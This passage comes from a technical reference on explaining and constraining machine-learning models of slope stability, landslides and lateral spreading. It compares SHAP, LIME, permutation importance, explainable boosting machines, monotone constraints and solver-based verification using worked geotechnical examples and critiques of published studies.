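Here f(z) is the trained model's prediction for an artificial slope z, and g(z) is the simple model's prediction. The weight π(z) is larger for artificial slopes that resemble the one under study. The simple model's coefficients show how the prediction responds to small changes in each input, but they depend on the width of the neighbourhood. A tree ensemble's output is constant between thresholds, so a very narrow neighbourhood gives coefficients of zero, while a wide one mixes slopes that behave differently.

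Permutation importance is how much accuracy the model loses when an analyst shuffles one input's values among the slopes. Unlike SHAP, it needs the recorded outcomes, so an input that the model uses wrongly can have large SHAP values but almost no permutation importance on new slopes.

A partial dependence curve shows how a model's average prediction changes with one input. For friction angle, the analyst gives every slope the same value, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. For the four dry slopes in the section on reference data, the average FS rises from 1.29 at φ = 30° to 1.88 at φ = 40°. These averages include steep slopes with weak soil and gentle slopes with strong soil, neither of which occurs in the data.

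Accumulated local effects avoid most of these combinations. The analyst divides the range of the input into intervals, moves each slope only across its own interval, averages the changes in prediction within each interval, and adds up the averages. With 5° intervals, the gentle slopes give a rise of 0.34 between 30° and 35°, and the steep ones give 0.24 between 35° and 40°. The total, 0.58, is close to the 0.59 from partial dependence because both calculations use the exact formula. With a tree ensemble they could differ much more, because partial dependence would include predictions for slopes unlike any in the training data.

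Opposite effects can cancel out in both curves. At a constant water pressure of 18 kPa, raising γ from 20 to 22 kN/m³ increases the FS of the slope in the worked example by 0.015. If the slope's cohesion were 14.8 kPa instead of 6 kPa, the same change would lower FS by 0.015, so a curve averaged over the two slopes would be flat.

Anchors are short if-then rules, such as "if ru is above 0.25 and β is above 35°, the slope fails". The algorithm looks for conditions under which the model almost always makes the same prediction, whatever the other inputs are.

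### Why correct results can disagree

These methods measure different things, so they can disagree even for a model as simple as the equation used earlier to compare databases:

FS = 1.24 + c/21.8 − 1.51 ru

Suppose half the slopes have a cohesion of 3 kPa and half 7 kPa, and that at each cohesion one slope in ten has ru = 0.3 and the rest are dry. The slope to explain is dry, with c = 7 kPa and an FS of 1.56.

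| Method | Quantity | c | ru |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, this slope | Contribution relative to the average slope | +0.092 | +0.045 |
| SHAP, whole database | Mean absolute value | 0.092 | 0.081 |
| LIME, this slope | Change in FS per standard deviation of the input | +0.092 | −0.136 |
| Permutation importance | Root-mean-square error in FS after shuffling | 0.130 | 0.192 |
| Partial dependence or accumulated local effects | Change in average FS over the input's range | +0.18 | −0.45 |
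| Anchors, this slope | Rule that guarantees "stable" | Not in the rule | ru = 0 |

Cohesion ranks first under SHAP, and water ranks first under every other method. The two inputs are independent and do not interact, so neither correlation nor interaction can explain the difference. Water has a large effect on a few slopes, and methods that use standard deviations or squared errors give extra weight to such effects. The Anchors rule leaves out cohesion because every dry slope in this database is stable, even with a cohesion of 3 kPa.

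The signs for ru also differ. Its SHAP value is positive because this slope is drier than average, while its LIME coefficient is negative because adding water would lower FS.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, measured how large such differences can be. They used the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions that is often used as a simple model of the weather. Their neural network predicted the system's state a short time ahead with an R² of 0.9999. They then calculated from the equations what each family of explanation methods should return.

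One family of methods, which includes SHAP, measures contributions from a baseline that the analyst chooses, and another uses a baseline built into the method. The sizes of the contributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for their own family, apart from one variant, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with the other family's reference. Their directions were more consistent, with 65% to 76% agreement even against the other family's reference. A low correlation between two methods is therefore poor evidence that either is faulty.

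The network's explanations could also be least realistic where its forecasts were best. Small errors do not grow in those regions, so a network can respond wrongly to its inputs and still forecast well. A slope classifier probably has the same weakness for slopes far from failure, where it can get the effect of water wrong and still correctly predict "stable".

### Slope studies that used several methods

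The 530-slope study, *The pre-trained explainable deep learning model with stacked denoising autoencoders*, combines Deep SHAP, KernelSHAP, partial dependence, LIME and Anchors, and concludes that together they explain its neural network reasonably well. *A comprehensive evaluation of ensemble machine learning in geotechnical stability analysis* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024) compares models on 742 cases with six inputs. It explains the best model, a boosted tree ensemble called CatBoost, with feature importance, sensitivity analysis and SHAP, and concludes that the results make ensemble learning more credible.

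To judge whether explanation methods agree, an engineer needs each input's rank and direction under each method. Agreement between Deep SHAP and KernelSHAP is weak evidence of stability because both estimate the same kind of quantity, so a match only checks the arithmetic. With only six inputs, rankings can also agree by chance. Two random rankings have the same first input one time in six and the same top three inputs, in any order, one time in twenty.

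### Different models trained on the same data

Chen and Fan trained five types of model on 10,819 landslides and 11,000 landslide-free points around the Three Gorges reservoir in China. They first used 19 inputs, then only the nine that site reports and geotechnical reasoning linked directly to landslides. Dropping the other ten reduced accuracy from 84.2% to 81.8% for XGBoost and from 84.5% to 80.5% for a convolutional neural network, a model type developed for images.

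The explanations became more consistent in return. With 19 inputs, elevation and slope angle had high SHAP values in every model, but the order of the other inputs and the direction of some of their effects varied between models. With nine inputs, slope angle and rainfall were important in every model. Chen and Fan also applied DeepLIFT to the two neural networks. It ranked rock type and rainfall highest, so it agreed with SHAP about rainfall but not about slope angle.

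They also compared the explanations of one landslide, at Wushanping, with a field report that named heavy rainfall as a key factor. With 19 inputs, only one combination of model and method picked out peak rainfall, but with nine inputs, most combinations picked out slope angle and some measure of rainfall.

Part of this improvement is automatic because the list of inputs is shorter. Three inputs drawn at random from a list of 19 include at least one of the two rainfall measures 30% of the time, compared with 58% for a list of nine. Site reports also guided the choice of the nine inputs, so agreement with a site report is not an independent test.

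Removing inputs still makes sense where they overlap. Chen and Fan checked for overlap using variance inflation factors, which measure how well the other inputs predict each one, and accepted values below 10. Their highest value was 8.98, so the other inputs accounted for 89% of that input's variance. A model can readily substitute one input for another when they overlap that much.

*Principled XAI analysis of the deep learning-based landslide susceptibility prediction model* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,035 landslides from a 2006 storm in South Korea, using 20 inputs. SHAP ranked geology, slope angle and soil series as the top three inputs, in that order, for a support vector machine, a random forest and a simple neural network. This agreement is very unlikely to be chance, although the models classified only 66% to 70% of the test points correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

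They ranked the inputs to a convolutional network, which reached 76%, by permutation importance. Geology and slope angle again ranked highest, but soil series fell to last or nearly last. The cause is unclear because the model, the explanation method and the number of training samples had all changed. Calculating permutation importance for the random forest as well would show whether the method was responsible.

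Slope aspect, the compass direction a slope faces, shows why a feature's effect needs to be checked in each model. In the support vector machine, its SHAP values rose steadily from 0° to 360°. Both angles mean north, so that trend comes from how aspect was recorded. In the random forest and the simple neural network, north-facing slopes had the lowest SHAP values and south-facing slopes the highest. Yet the paper's discussion describes north-facing slopes as more susceptible and attributes this to Korea's climate.

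### Rainfall and debris flows after wildfires

Heavy rain on burned ground can start a debris flow, a fast-moving mixture of water, soil and rock. Ledingham, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Post-Wildfire Debris-Flow Prediction*, trained models on 1,550 records from the western United States, each describing one burned basin in one storm. They repeated five-fold cross-validation ten times, which gave 50 different splits into training and test data, and ranked ten inputs by mean absolute SHAP value in four models. The table shows the ranks of eight of them:

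| Input | Random forest | XGBoost | CatBoost | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total storm rainfall | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Peak 15-minute rainfall | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Peak 30-minute rainfall | 1 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Peak 60-minute rainfall | 3 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Share of basin steep and badly burned | 5 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Soil erodibility | 10 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Average burn severity | 8 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Basin area | 9 | 7 | 6 | 10 |

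The models perform almost equally well, scoring from 0.620 to 0.637 on the study's main measure, which counts hits against misses and false alarms. A rainfall input ranks first in every model, but not always the same one. The three peak intensities have rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 with one another, so a model can use any of them in place of the others. Combining them into one group, like the foundation inputs of the road embankments, would give a steadier ranking. Soil erodibility moved from third to tenth, although no other input is such a close substitute for it.

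Part of the variation may come from the scale of the output. By default, the SHAP software explains probabilities for a random forest but log-odds for XGBoost and CatBoost, and this difference can change the ranking of features (see the section on preparing the model).

Ledingham and colleagues also tracked TabPFN's SHAP values across the 50 splits. Total rainfall and the 15- and 30-minute peaks stayed important in nearly all of them, while burn severity and basin area had smaller and more variable values. They advise reporting those two with their variation between splits. They also say that the inputs least stable across splits are the ones whose ranks differ most between models, but the table does not support this. Across models, burn severity ranks between seventh and ninth, while the 30-minute peak ranges from first to eighth.

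The direction of each input's effect was more stable than its importance rank. In all four models, higher values of every input with a clear physical effect moved the prediction in the expected direction.

### Retraining the same model

Even models of the same type can learn different things from the same data. In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) tested this with artificial maps of sea-surface temperature. Each map had 460 cells, and the outcome was the sum of one term per cell, so each cell's true contribution was known. They used nine levels of correlation between cells and four training-set sizes, from 1,000 to a million maps. For each combination, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

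With 1,000 maps, stronger correlation made the match between the SHAP values and the true contributions vary far more, so that some explanations were very good and others poor, but it did not reduce the average match. With a million maps, the networks recovered the true contributions almost perfectly at every level of correlation.

Krell and colleagues then checked whether SHAP described the networks accurately. Changing the cells with large SHAP values still changed the predictions about as much as expected, even under strong correlation. They conclude that the networks themselves had learned different functions that predicted equally well. LIME showed practically no agreement with the true contributions, and they left it out of the comparison.

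In the same study, explanations that agreed across the ten networks also tended to match the truth, so an analyst who does not know the truth can retrain the model and treat disagreement as a warning. Combining neighbouring cells into larger squares also improved the match, and grouping correlated soil properties applies the same remedy. A slope dataset has far fewer inputs than these maps, but it often has fewer than 1,000 rows too.

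### Resampling the slopes

The bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on which slopes are in the dataset. From a dataset of n slopes, the analyst draws n at random with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats the process. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the slopes and includes some of the others more than once.

Suppose a table has 100 slopes like those in the comparison of methods above, ten of them wet. Cohesion has the higher mean absolute SHAP value in the full table. But a bootstrap sample usually has between 5 and 16 wet slopes, and water ranks first in about 30% of samples. The model is the exact formula every time, so this variation comes entirely from the mix of slopes. A model fitted to each sample would add further variation, because the model itself would also change.

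A full test for a slope model would run as follows:

1. Merge copies of the same slope, and keep slopes from one site or source paper together when resampling. Otherwise the results will look steadier than they are.
2. Refit the model on at least 200 bootstrap samples, including the choice of its settings. Explain the same slopes with the same reference data each time, so that only the model changes. Then repeat the calculation with the explained slopes and reference data taken from each sample, which adds the effect of the mix of slopes.
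3. Refit the model on the full training table with about 20 random seeds. This step says nothing about an XGBoost model that uses every row and column for every tree, because such a model does not depend on the seed.
4. Train at least two other types of model and keep those with similar accuracy on held-out slopes. Use the same output scale, reference data and value function (interventional or conditional) for all of them.
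5. Calculate permutation importance on held-out slopes and draw curves of accumulated local effects. Where they disagree with SHAP, work out whether the difference in what they measure can explain it.
6. For each input, report the median rank, the range that contains 95% of the ranks, and the share of refits in which the effect had the expected direction.

A result should count as a finding only if it holds in nearly all the refits, say 95%, and in every model of similar accuracy. If unit weight ranks anywhere from third to sixth, the paper should give that range and not call it the fifth most important input. The debris-flow study seems to show that rainfall is important as a group, but not that the 30-minute peak ranks first. This test might also have shown that the rising SHAP values for unit weight among the 107 slopes compared with GeoStudio were unstable, since the trend disappeared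 when the researchers enlarged the dataset.

### Errors that every model shares

Models trained on the same data can agree with each other and still be wrong about the ground. Nearly every bootstrap sample from the 627-row slope table will contain many of the rows that duplicate a slope but list only a third of its cohesion. Every refit will therefore tend to underestimate the effect of cohesion, and the narrow range of results will make the estimate look reliable. In Christchurch, several types of model associated stronger shaking with less lateral spreading.

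How researchers choose their samples can have the same effect. Chen and Fan placed their landslide-free points at least 3 km from any landslide. Inputs that change slowly across a region, such as rainfall and elevation, may therefore separate landslide points from landslide-free points well in any model, whether or not those inputs cause landslides.

Withholding whole sites or events is a harder test of both explanations and accuracy than splitting the data at random. Ledingham and colleagues withheld two large fires in turn, each time training TabPFN on all the other fires. In one fire, the SHAP values for peak 15-minute rainfall clearly increased with that rainfall across basins. In the other, the relation was weak, even though this input had stayed important in nearly all of the 50 random splits.

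## Constraining the model and proving that it obeys physical rules

When engineers cannot correct the records behind an implausible effect, they may have to correct the model. The simplest way is a monotone constraint, a training rule that lets the prediction move in only one direction as a given input rises.

### Monotone constraints

XGBoost applies the constraint at each split. Suppose a model predicts FS, and the analyst requires that FS never rise with ru. XGBoost rejects any split on ru that would give the wetter slopes the higher FS. It also limits the values of later leaves so that later splits can't undo the constraint. In the small tree used to explain TreeSHAP, the 60 drier slopes had an FS of 1.6 and the 40 wetter ones averaged 1.10. XGBoost would use the midpoint, 1.35, as the minimum for every later leaf on the drier side and the maximum for every later leaf on the wetter side.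 If some gentle, wet slopes averaged 1.5 in the records, their leaf would still get at most 1.35. With these limits, each tree obeys the constraint, and so does the sum of the trees.

*Interpretable and Calibrated XGBoost Framework for Risk-Informed Probabilistic Prediction of Slope Stability* applies such constraints to a model developed from 627 case histories. The predicted probability of failure can only fall as cohesion and friction angle increase, and can only rise as slope angle, height and ru increase. The study lists no constraint on unit weight, which is a cautious choice because the direction of its effect is the hardest to settle. The model's accuracy is 0.80 and its AUC is 0.88.

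The study reports that SHAP "validated" physically consistent influences, but the constraints had already fixed the direction of five of the six effects. With a single reference slope, interventional SHAP must give each constrained input the expected sign, because every step in calculating that input's SHAP value changes only that input. The signs would have been the same even if the records contained no evidence of these directions. A fairer test would train the model twice on the same data, with and without constraints. If the unconstrained model also showed the expected directions, that would be evidence from the records, and the difference in accuracy between the two models would show how much accuracy is lost by adding the constraints.

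The study's ranking is still somewhat informative because constraints do not fix the size of an input's effect, although they can change it. Where the records show a trend opposite to the one the constraint requires, the constrained model's predictions tend to stay flat as that input varies, which lowers the input's mean absolute SHAP value. This may be part of the reason ru ranked last.

Constraints also do not make the predicted probabilities accurate. The study's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for failure, 0 for stability), is 0.14. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25. The predicted probabilities differ from the observed failure rates by 0.10 on average and by up to 0.19. The study sorts slopes into low risk (below 0.01), medium risk (0.01 to 0.10) and high risk (above 0.10). An average error of 0.10 is as wide as the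 low and medium classes together, so the model cannot reliably separate low from medium risk unless its errors are much smaller near zero.

### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) does not need SHAP, because an engineer can plot every part of it. It predicts log-odds as a constant, plus a curve for each input, plus a surface for each selected pair of inputs:

s = s₀ + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

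Training starts from the log-odds of the outcome in the data. The algorithm then fits the remaining error with a tree that uses one input and has at most three leaves. It adds 1% of that tree's output to the model, moves to the next input, and repeats the cycle for up to 5,000 rounds. Because each tree uses only one input, the trees for each input add up to a single curve. The algorithm then finds the pairs of inputs that best reduce the remaining error and fits a surface for each pair in the same way.

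*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* applies this to the Christchurch data, with five curves and ten surfaces. One immediately visible fault was that groundwater shallower than 0.7 m lowered the predicted risk. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and lateral spreading had occurred at only two of them.

Other faults were harder to see. PGA appears in its own curve and in four surfaces, so a reader has to combine five graphs to learn the effect of stronger shaking. The most influential term was the surface for elevation and PGA. The paper gives no physical explanation for it, but suggests that elevation stands in for soil type or closeness to a river.

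The researchers then edited the model by hand. They replaced the curves for PGA and groundwater with smooth ones that only rise or only fall, and the curve for distance from the river with a step. They also replaced the parts of three surfaces that differed most from these new curves. Accuracy on the test sites fell from 0.80 to 0.75. The edits corrected 56 predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong, including 78 new false alarms.

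One of the predictions that the edit made wrong was for the strongly shaken site 90 m from the river that did not spread. The edit raised the score for distance and PGA there from −3.7 to +3.2, which agrees with physics but led the model to predict spreading. The researchers still prefer the edited model because engineers can trust how it makes predictions. However, they did not edit the surface for elevation and PGA, so the model may still predict less spreading under stronger shaking at some elevations.

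### Linear formulas for road embankments

A linear formula is even simpler. Alqawasmeh fitted eight of them to 276 finite-element results for road embankments. Each formula gives FS as a constant plus a coefficient times each input, so an engineer can check the coefficients directly against soil mechanics.

In seven of the eight formulas, FS rises by 0.03 per degree of slope angle, which would be a serious error if the angles were measured from the horizontal. The column is probably mislabelled and gives angles from the vertical, in which case a larger angle means a gentler slope and the sign is correct. Most of the angles are 56.3° or 63.4°, which are the angles that slopes of 1.5:1 and 2:1 (horizontal to vertical) make with the vertical. If the average angle of 58.2° were measured from the horizontal, the average friction angle of 33.75° would give a friction term of only 0.41 in the long-slope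 formula, but the average FS in the data is 2.19. An engineer who entered 26.6° for a 2:1 slope instead of 63.4° would lower the predicted FS by almost 1 in one of the two formulas that the paper recommends.

The coefficient of the dilatancy angle, which describes how much a soil expands as it shears, is +0.008 in ordinary regression and −0.093 in a formula fitted by the Lasso method. Based on the summary statistics, the dilatancy angle appears to be exactly 0.15 times the friction angle in every row, which would explain the difference. The two formulas split the same effect differently between the two angles, but adding 0.15 times the dilatancy coefficient to the friction coefficient gives 0.0558 per degree of friction angle in both. Reading the coefficients separately is misleading here for the same reason that reading SHAP values separately is misleading when inputs are linked.

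### Readability against accuracy

The argument for readable models is that engineers can inspect them directly, without a separate explanation that could misrepresent them. Engineers can also correct a curve in the model, whereas SHAP can only reveal a fault. For a linear formula, SHAP adds nothing because the SHAP values follow directly from the coefficients.

A common objection to readable models is that they predict less accurately. In Christchurch, XGBoost reached an accuracy of 0.84 against the EBM's 0.80. For the embankments, most of the linear formulas had an R² of about 0.75 on test data, compared with 0.99 for gradient boosting. These R² values may not be comparable, because the paper also reports that a nearest-neighbour model had a lower R² than the formulas (0.71) but a smaller error (0.22 against 0.35), which is impossible if both were tested on the same slopes.

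Even the best formulas were slightly less accurate than two ordinary slope-stability methods, Bishop and Morgenstern-Price, which each had an error of 0.33 against the finite-element results. Both methods use statics, and any slope program runs them in moments, so the formulas offer little advantage except in hand calculation. An EBM is easier to justify because it loses less accuracy and its task has no comparable standard calculation.

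### Searching the whole input range

Neither a constraint nor an edited curve proves that a model obeys a physical rule, and plots and test cases cover only some of the possible inputs. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Krishna Kumar checks every possible input with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that determines whether any values of the variables satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions.

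The method works because a tree ensemble divides the input space into a finite number of boxes and has a constant output in each. Kumar writes every tree as nested if-then-else statements, adds their outputs, and uses the solver to search for an input that breaks a given rule. The solver either returns such an input or proves that none exists within the stated ranges.

He tests four rules on models with four inputs: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest free face, ground slope and PGA.

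| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Deep groundwater | No predicted spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 m |
| Shaking | Raising PGA alone never lowers the predicted risk |
| Distance | No predicted spreading more than 2.5 km from a free face when PGA is below 0.35 g |
| Flat ground | The same as the distance rule, but only where the slope is below 0.1% |

The shaking rule follows from soil dynamics. The thresholds in the other rules are judgements for Christchurch, and another site would need its own. The flat-ground rule covers part of the region that the distance rule covers, so any model that satisfies the distance rule also satisfies the flat-ground rule.

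The paper illustrates the search with two trees. The first uses groundwater depth and PGA:

| Output of tree 1 (log-odds) | PGA below 0.42 g | PGA of 0.42 g or more |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwater shallower than 2.5 m | +0.30 | +0.50 |
| Groundwater at 2.5 m or deeper | −0.10 | +0.05 |

The second tree adds 0.20 within 1 km of a free face and subtracts 0.30 farther away. To test the deep-groundwater rule, the solver considers only depths above 5 m, which leaves the bottom row of the table. Four totals are possible:

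| Distance to free face | PGA below 0.42 g | PGA of 0.42 g or more |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 km | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| 1 km or more | −0.40 | −0.25 |

A positive total means predicted spreading, so the model breaks the rule everywhere within 1 km of a free face. The solver might return a depth of 5.5 m, a distance of 0.5 km and a PGA of 0.45 g, where the predicted probability of spreading is 56%.

These two trees satisfy every sensible monotone constraint. Deeper groundwater and greater distance always lower the output, and stronger shaking always raises it. A constraint fixes only the direction of an effect, so it cannot make deep groundwater outweigh all other factors.

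### What the solver found

The full XGBoost model has 100 trees and 2,380 leaves, and the solver needed less than a second for each rule. Kumar trained the models on 5,832 of the 7,291 sites and measured their accuracy on the rest:

| Model | Test accuracy | Rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 82.5% | None |
| XGBoost, monotone in groundwater, distance and PGA | 69.3% | Shaking |
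| EBM, unconstrained | 80.1% | None |
| EBM, monotone in PGA only | 70.5% | Shaking |
| EBM, monotone in all four inputs | 67.2% | Shaking, distance, flat ground |

The number of rules obeyed is a crude score because it counts tiny violations the same as serious ones. The last model breaks the deep-groundwater rule at a depth of 5.003 m with a predicted probability of 50.3%. Unconstrained XGBoost breaks the distance rule in a strip only about 5 m wide. The solver was thorough enough to find that strip, in 0.19 seconds, while a grid of 1.6 billion points missed it, but a violation so small would hardly affect a real decision. To find the serious ones, an analyst could use the solver to search for inputs that break a rule with a predicted probability above, say, 80%.

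One violation in the paper is serious. It is the faulty prediction from the start of this reference, which looks sensible on a SHAP chart. Unconstrained XGBoost predicts spreading with a probability of 91% at a site with these inputs:

| Input | Value | SHAP value (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to free face | 1.21 km | +1.67 |
| PGA | 0.51 g | +0.61 |
| Ground slope | 4.86% | +0.52 |
| Groundwater depth | 5.65 m | −0.12 |

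The model's fault is that groundwater depth had little effect on this prediction, so SHAP correctly ranks it last. For the model to obey the rule with the other contributions unchanged, groundwater's contribution would have had to be −2.43 or lower. SHAP values do not include this requirement, so the engineer has to supply it. The top bar could also have alerted a careful reader, because it shows a contribution of +1.67 from a distance of 1.21 km to the free face, while spreading along the Avon reached little more than 600 m inland.

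The same search would work for a slope classifier with the six usual inputs. A uniform dry slope has an FS above 1 if its slope angle is smaller than its friction angle, whatever its height and cohesion. A solver can check whether the model ever predicts failure for such a slope. No monotone constraint can express this rule, because it compares two inputs. The opposite rule is that a dry slope without cohesion fails if it is steeper than its friction angle. Some records in Ma and colleagues' table contradict this second rule, so the predictions of a model trained on that table could well violate it.

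Such a proof holds only within the chosen input ranges. It cannot show that the rules are sufficient or that the predictions match how the ground behaves. The method also suits tree-based models much better than neural networks, which take far more computation to verify.

### Whether the lost accuracy was real skill

Predicting "no spreading" everywhere would be correct for 58% of the sites. Unconstrained XGBoost improves on that by about 24 percentage points, and the monotone version by only 11. None of the 33 models Kumar trained was both more than 80% accurate and fully compliant with the physical rules. One could conclude that making a model obey physics removes more than half of its skill.

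But most of the loss in accuracy comes from constraining one input, PGA. Constraining it alone lowered the EBM's accuracy from 80.1% to 70.5%, and constraining the other three inputs as well lowered it by only 3.3 points more. Much of the unconstrained models' accuracy therefore came from using PGA in a way that contradicts soil dynamics. Since PGA can stand in for location in these data, a model tested on a random split can score well by learning which districts spread.

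That knowledge may reflect real differences in soil type, and it helps to map the 2011 damage. But in a future earthquake with a different pattern of shaking, the same PGA values would occur in other districts, and the knowledge would be misleading.

Three experiments could separate the two kinds of skill. An analyst could withhold whole districts from training and see whether the unconstrained model is still more accurate. Replacing PGA with map coordinates would test whether PGA was acting as a proxy for location; if it was, accuracy would hardly change. The hardest test would be to predict spreading in another earthquake. Without such tests, the 13-point difference for XGBoost shows only how much the constraints reduce accuracy on a random split of one event. Elsewhere, they could reduce it less or even increase it.

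### Inputs that guarantee a prediction

The solver can also produce a different kind of explanation, a minimal sufficient set of inputs. The values of these inputs guarantee the predicted class whatever the other inputs are, and removing any input from the set would break that guarantee. Kumar's procedure starts with all the inputs fixed and frees them one at a time. If the solver proves that the prediction cannot change, the freed input is not needed in the set.

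The site in the two-tree example has groundwater at 5.5 m, a free face 0.5 km away and a PGA of 0.45 g. The short distance alone guarantees that the model predicts spreading, because the second tree adds 0.20 and the first can subtract at most 0.10. The only minimal sufficient set therefore contains just distance.

Relative to a reference site with groundwater at 1.5 m, a free face 1.5 km away and a PGA of 0.40 g, the SHAP values are +0.50 for distance to the free face, −0.425 for groundwater and +0.175 for PGA. Groundwater has a large SHAP value even though it cannot change the predicted class. Kumar proposes measuring how often the highest-ranked SHAP inputs match the minimal sufficient set, but reports no results.

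Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, regard such mismatches as errors in SHAP. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set and irrelevant otherwise. They prove that, for functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs, an irrelevant input can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. Their earlier paper, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), gives cases where a relevant input has a Shapley value of zero.

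A small example in Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, shows both faults at once. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When both inputs are 1, the first alone guarantees the output of 1. If all four combinations are equally common, the average output is 0.75. It is 1 when only the first input is known and 1.25 when only the second is known. The first input therefore raises the average by 0.25 when it is added first and lowers it by 0.25 when it is added second, so its SHAP value is zero. The second input's SHAP value is +0.25.

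The exact zero depends on the reference data. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) assume in *The Explanation Game*, as these papers generally do, that the inputs are independent and all their values are equally common. If the second input were 1 in a different share of the reference cases, the first would no longer receive exactly zero, but the second would still rank higher as long as that share stayed below three quarters. The reversed ranking therefore does not require the second input's values to be equally common.

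The zero SHAP value also requires an input whose effect changes direction. Switching the first input from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1.5 when the second input is 0 and lowers it by 0.5 when the second is 1. When a monotone model's prediction is compared with its prediction for a single reference slope, all the steps for one input have the same sign, so they cannot cancel. Monotone constraints therefore prevent this fault, although an irrelevant input can still receive credit.

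### Whether SHAP and relevance should agree

One objection to the proof is that SHAP was never meant to measure relevance. It divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs, and an input can contribute to that difference without being needed to guarantee the class. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva reply that SHAP also disagrees with adversarial examples, which are small changes to the inputs that alter a prediction. This does not address the objection, because adversarial examples and sufficient sets both concern whether a prediction can change. The proof shows that an engineer should not read a high SHAP value as "this input decided the outcome", but it does not show that SHAP divides the difference wrongly.

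Other defenders appeal to experience. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* warns against "explainability nihilism" and reports that different methods usually give a fairly coherent picture of a model. It describes its own examples as anecdotal. The earlier comparison of six methods on one simple slope formula shows that methods can differ even when the inputs are uncorrelated and do not interact. Létoffé and colleagues quote another defence, that SHAP has contributed to many published discoveries, and reply that a method's popularity cannot show that it is rigorous. They want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP.

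### Corrected scores

The critics' proposals still build on the Shapley formula. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) blame the value function, not the formula, and propose a different value function in which v(S) is 1 if the inputs in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they do not. An input then receives a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. *The Explanation Game* describes nuSHAP, a program that estimates these scores. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) offers other measures derived from the Shapley value as possible repairs.

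In their 2026 paper, Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five inputs under SHAP and nuSHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap from 0 to 1. The average overlap was zero for images of handwritten digits, about 0.7 for a dataset with six inputs and 0.84 for one with four. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that the two rankings have essentially no correlation. Slope models are closer in number of inputs to the two smaller datasets, although rankings of a few inputs also overlap more by chance.

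The slope from the first worked example, which has an FS of 0.831, shows what the new scores offer. The reference slope has more cohesion, a higher friction angle and no water pressure. Suppose the prediction to explain is that FS is below 1, and each freed input can take any value between those of the two slopes. Low cohesion and high ru are the only pair that guarantees failure, because with both fixed, FS is only 0.959 even at the reference slope's friction angle.

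| Input | SHAP value (FS) | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| c | −0.231 | 0.5 |
| φ | −0.170 | 0 |
| ru | −0.443 | 0.5 |

Unlike the SHAP values, the corrected score of zero for φ shows that raising the friction angle to 35° would not make this slope stable. However, the corrected scores do not show that water lowers FS almost twice as much as cohesion does. They also depend on how the analyst defines an unchanged prediction. If a change in FS of more than 0.05 counts as a changed prediction, all three inputs must be fixed to guarantee the same result, and each one scores ⅓.

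This analysis needs no logic solver if the slope model is monotone in every input. To test whether a set of inputs guarantees failure, the engineer gives all the other inputs their most favourable values and runs the model once. Six inputs form 64 sets, so testing them all takes 64 runs, the same number as an exact SHAP calculation with one reference slope.

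## Using an explanation in an engineering decision

Researchers have proposed using SHAP to help screen large numbers of slopes, choose what to measure, choose a remedy, set warning thresholds and justify a design to a reviewer. Each of these decisions needs information that a SHAP explanation does not contain.

### Screening many slopes

Suppose a road has 1,000 slopes, ten of which will fail, and a classifier flags 90% of those ten and 10% of the rest. The inspection list then has 108 slopes, 99 of which are sound. SHAP cannot shorten the list, because it divides each prediction among the inputs whether or not the prediction is correct. To rank the slopes for inspection, the owner needs failure probabilities that are accurate for this road and an estimate of the harm each failure would do.

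SHAP can help plan the visits. If ru accounts for most of a slope's high score, but the ru value is only the database average filled in for a missing reading, the inspector should measure the pore pressure first.

A ranking of factors for the whole road is a poor guide to any one slope. *The Transparency Revolution in Geohazard Science*, a systematic review of 87 studies by Tosan, Nourani and colleagues (2026), describes a regional landslide model in which slope and elevation ranked highest. A local analysis of three landslides in the same region found a different main factor for each. The review concludes that using one mitigation strategy for the whole region would be flawed. That conclusion is fair, but a local explanation, like a regional ranking, describes the model, so it does not establish what caused the three landslides.

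An association does not have to be causal to be useful for screening. The 2026 review *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* gives the example of a link between vegetation and the loss of structures. This link may help identify places at risk even if changing the vegetation would not reduce the loss.

### Choosing what to measure

A measurement is most useful where an input is uncertain and FS is sensitive to it. The SHAP value measures neither. Take the slope from the worked example, with an FS of 0.831, and suppose that piezometers (instruments that measure water pressure in the ground) already give ru closely, while the strengths come from a few old tests:

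| Input | SHAP value | Uncertainty | Effect on FS |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | −0.231 | ±3 kPa | ±0.115 |
| φ | −0.170 | ±2° | about ±0.05 |
| ru | −0.443 | ±0.02 | ±0.027 |

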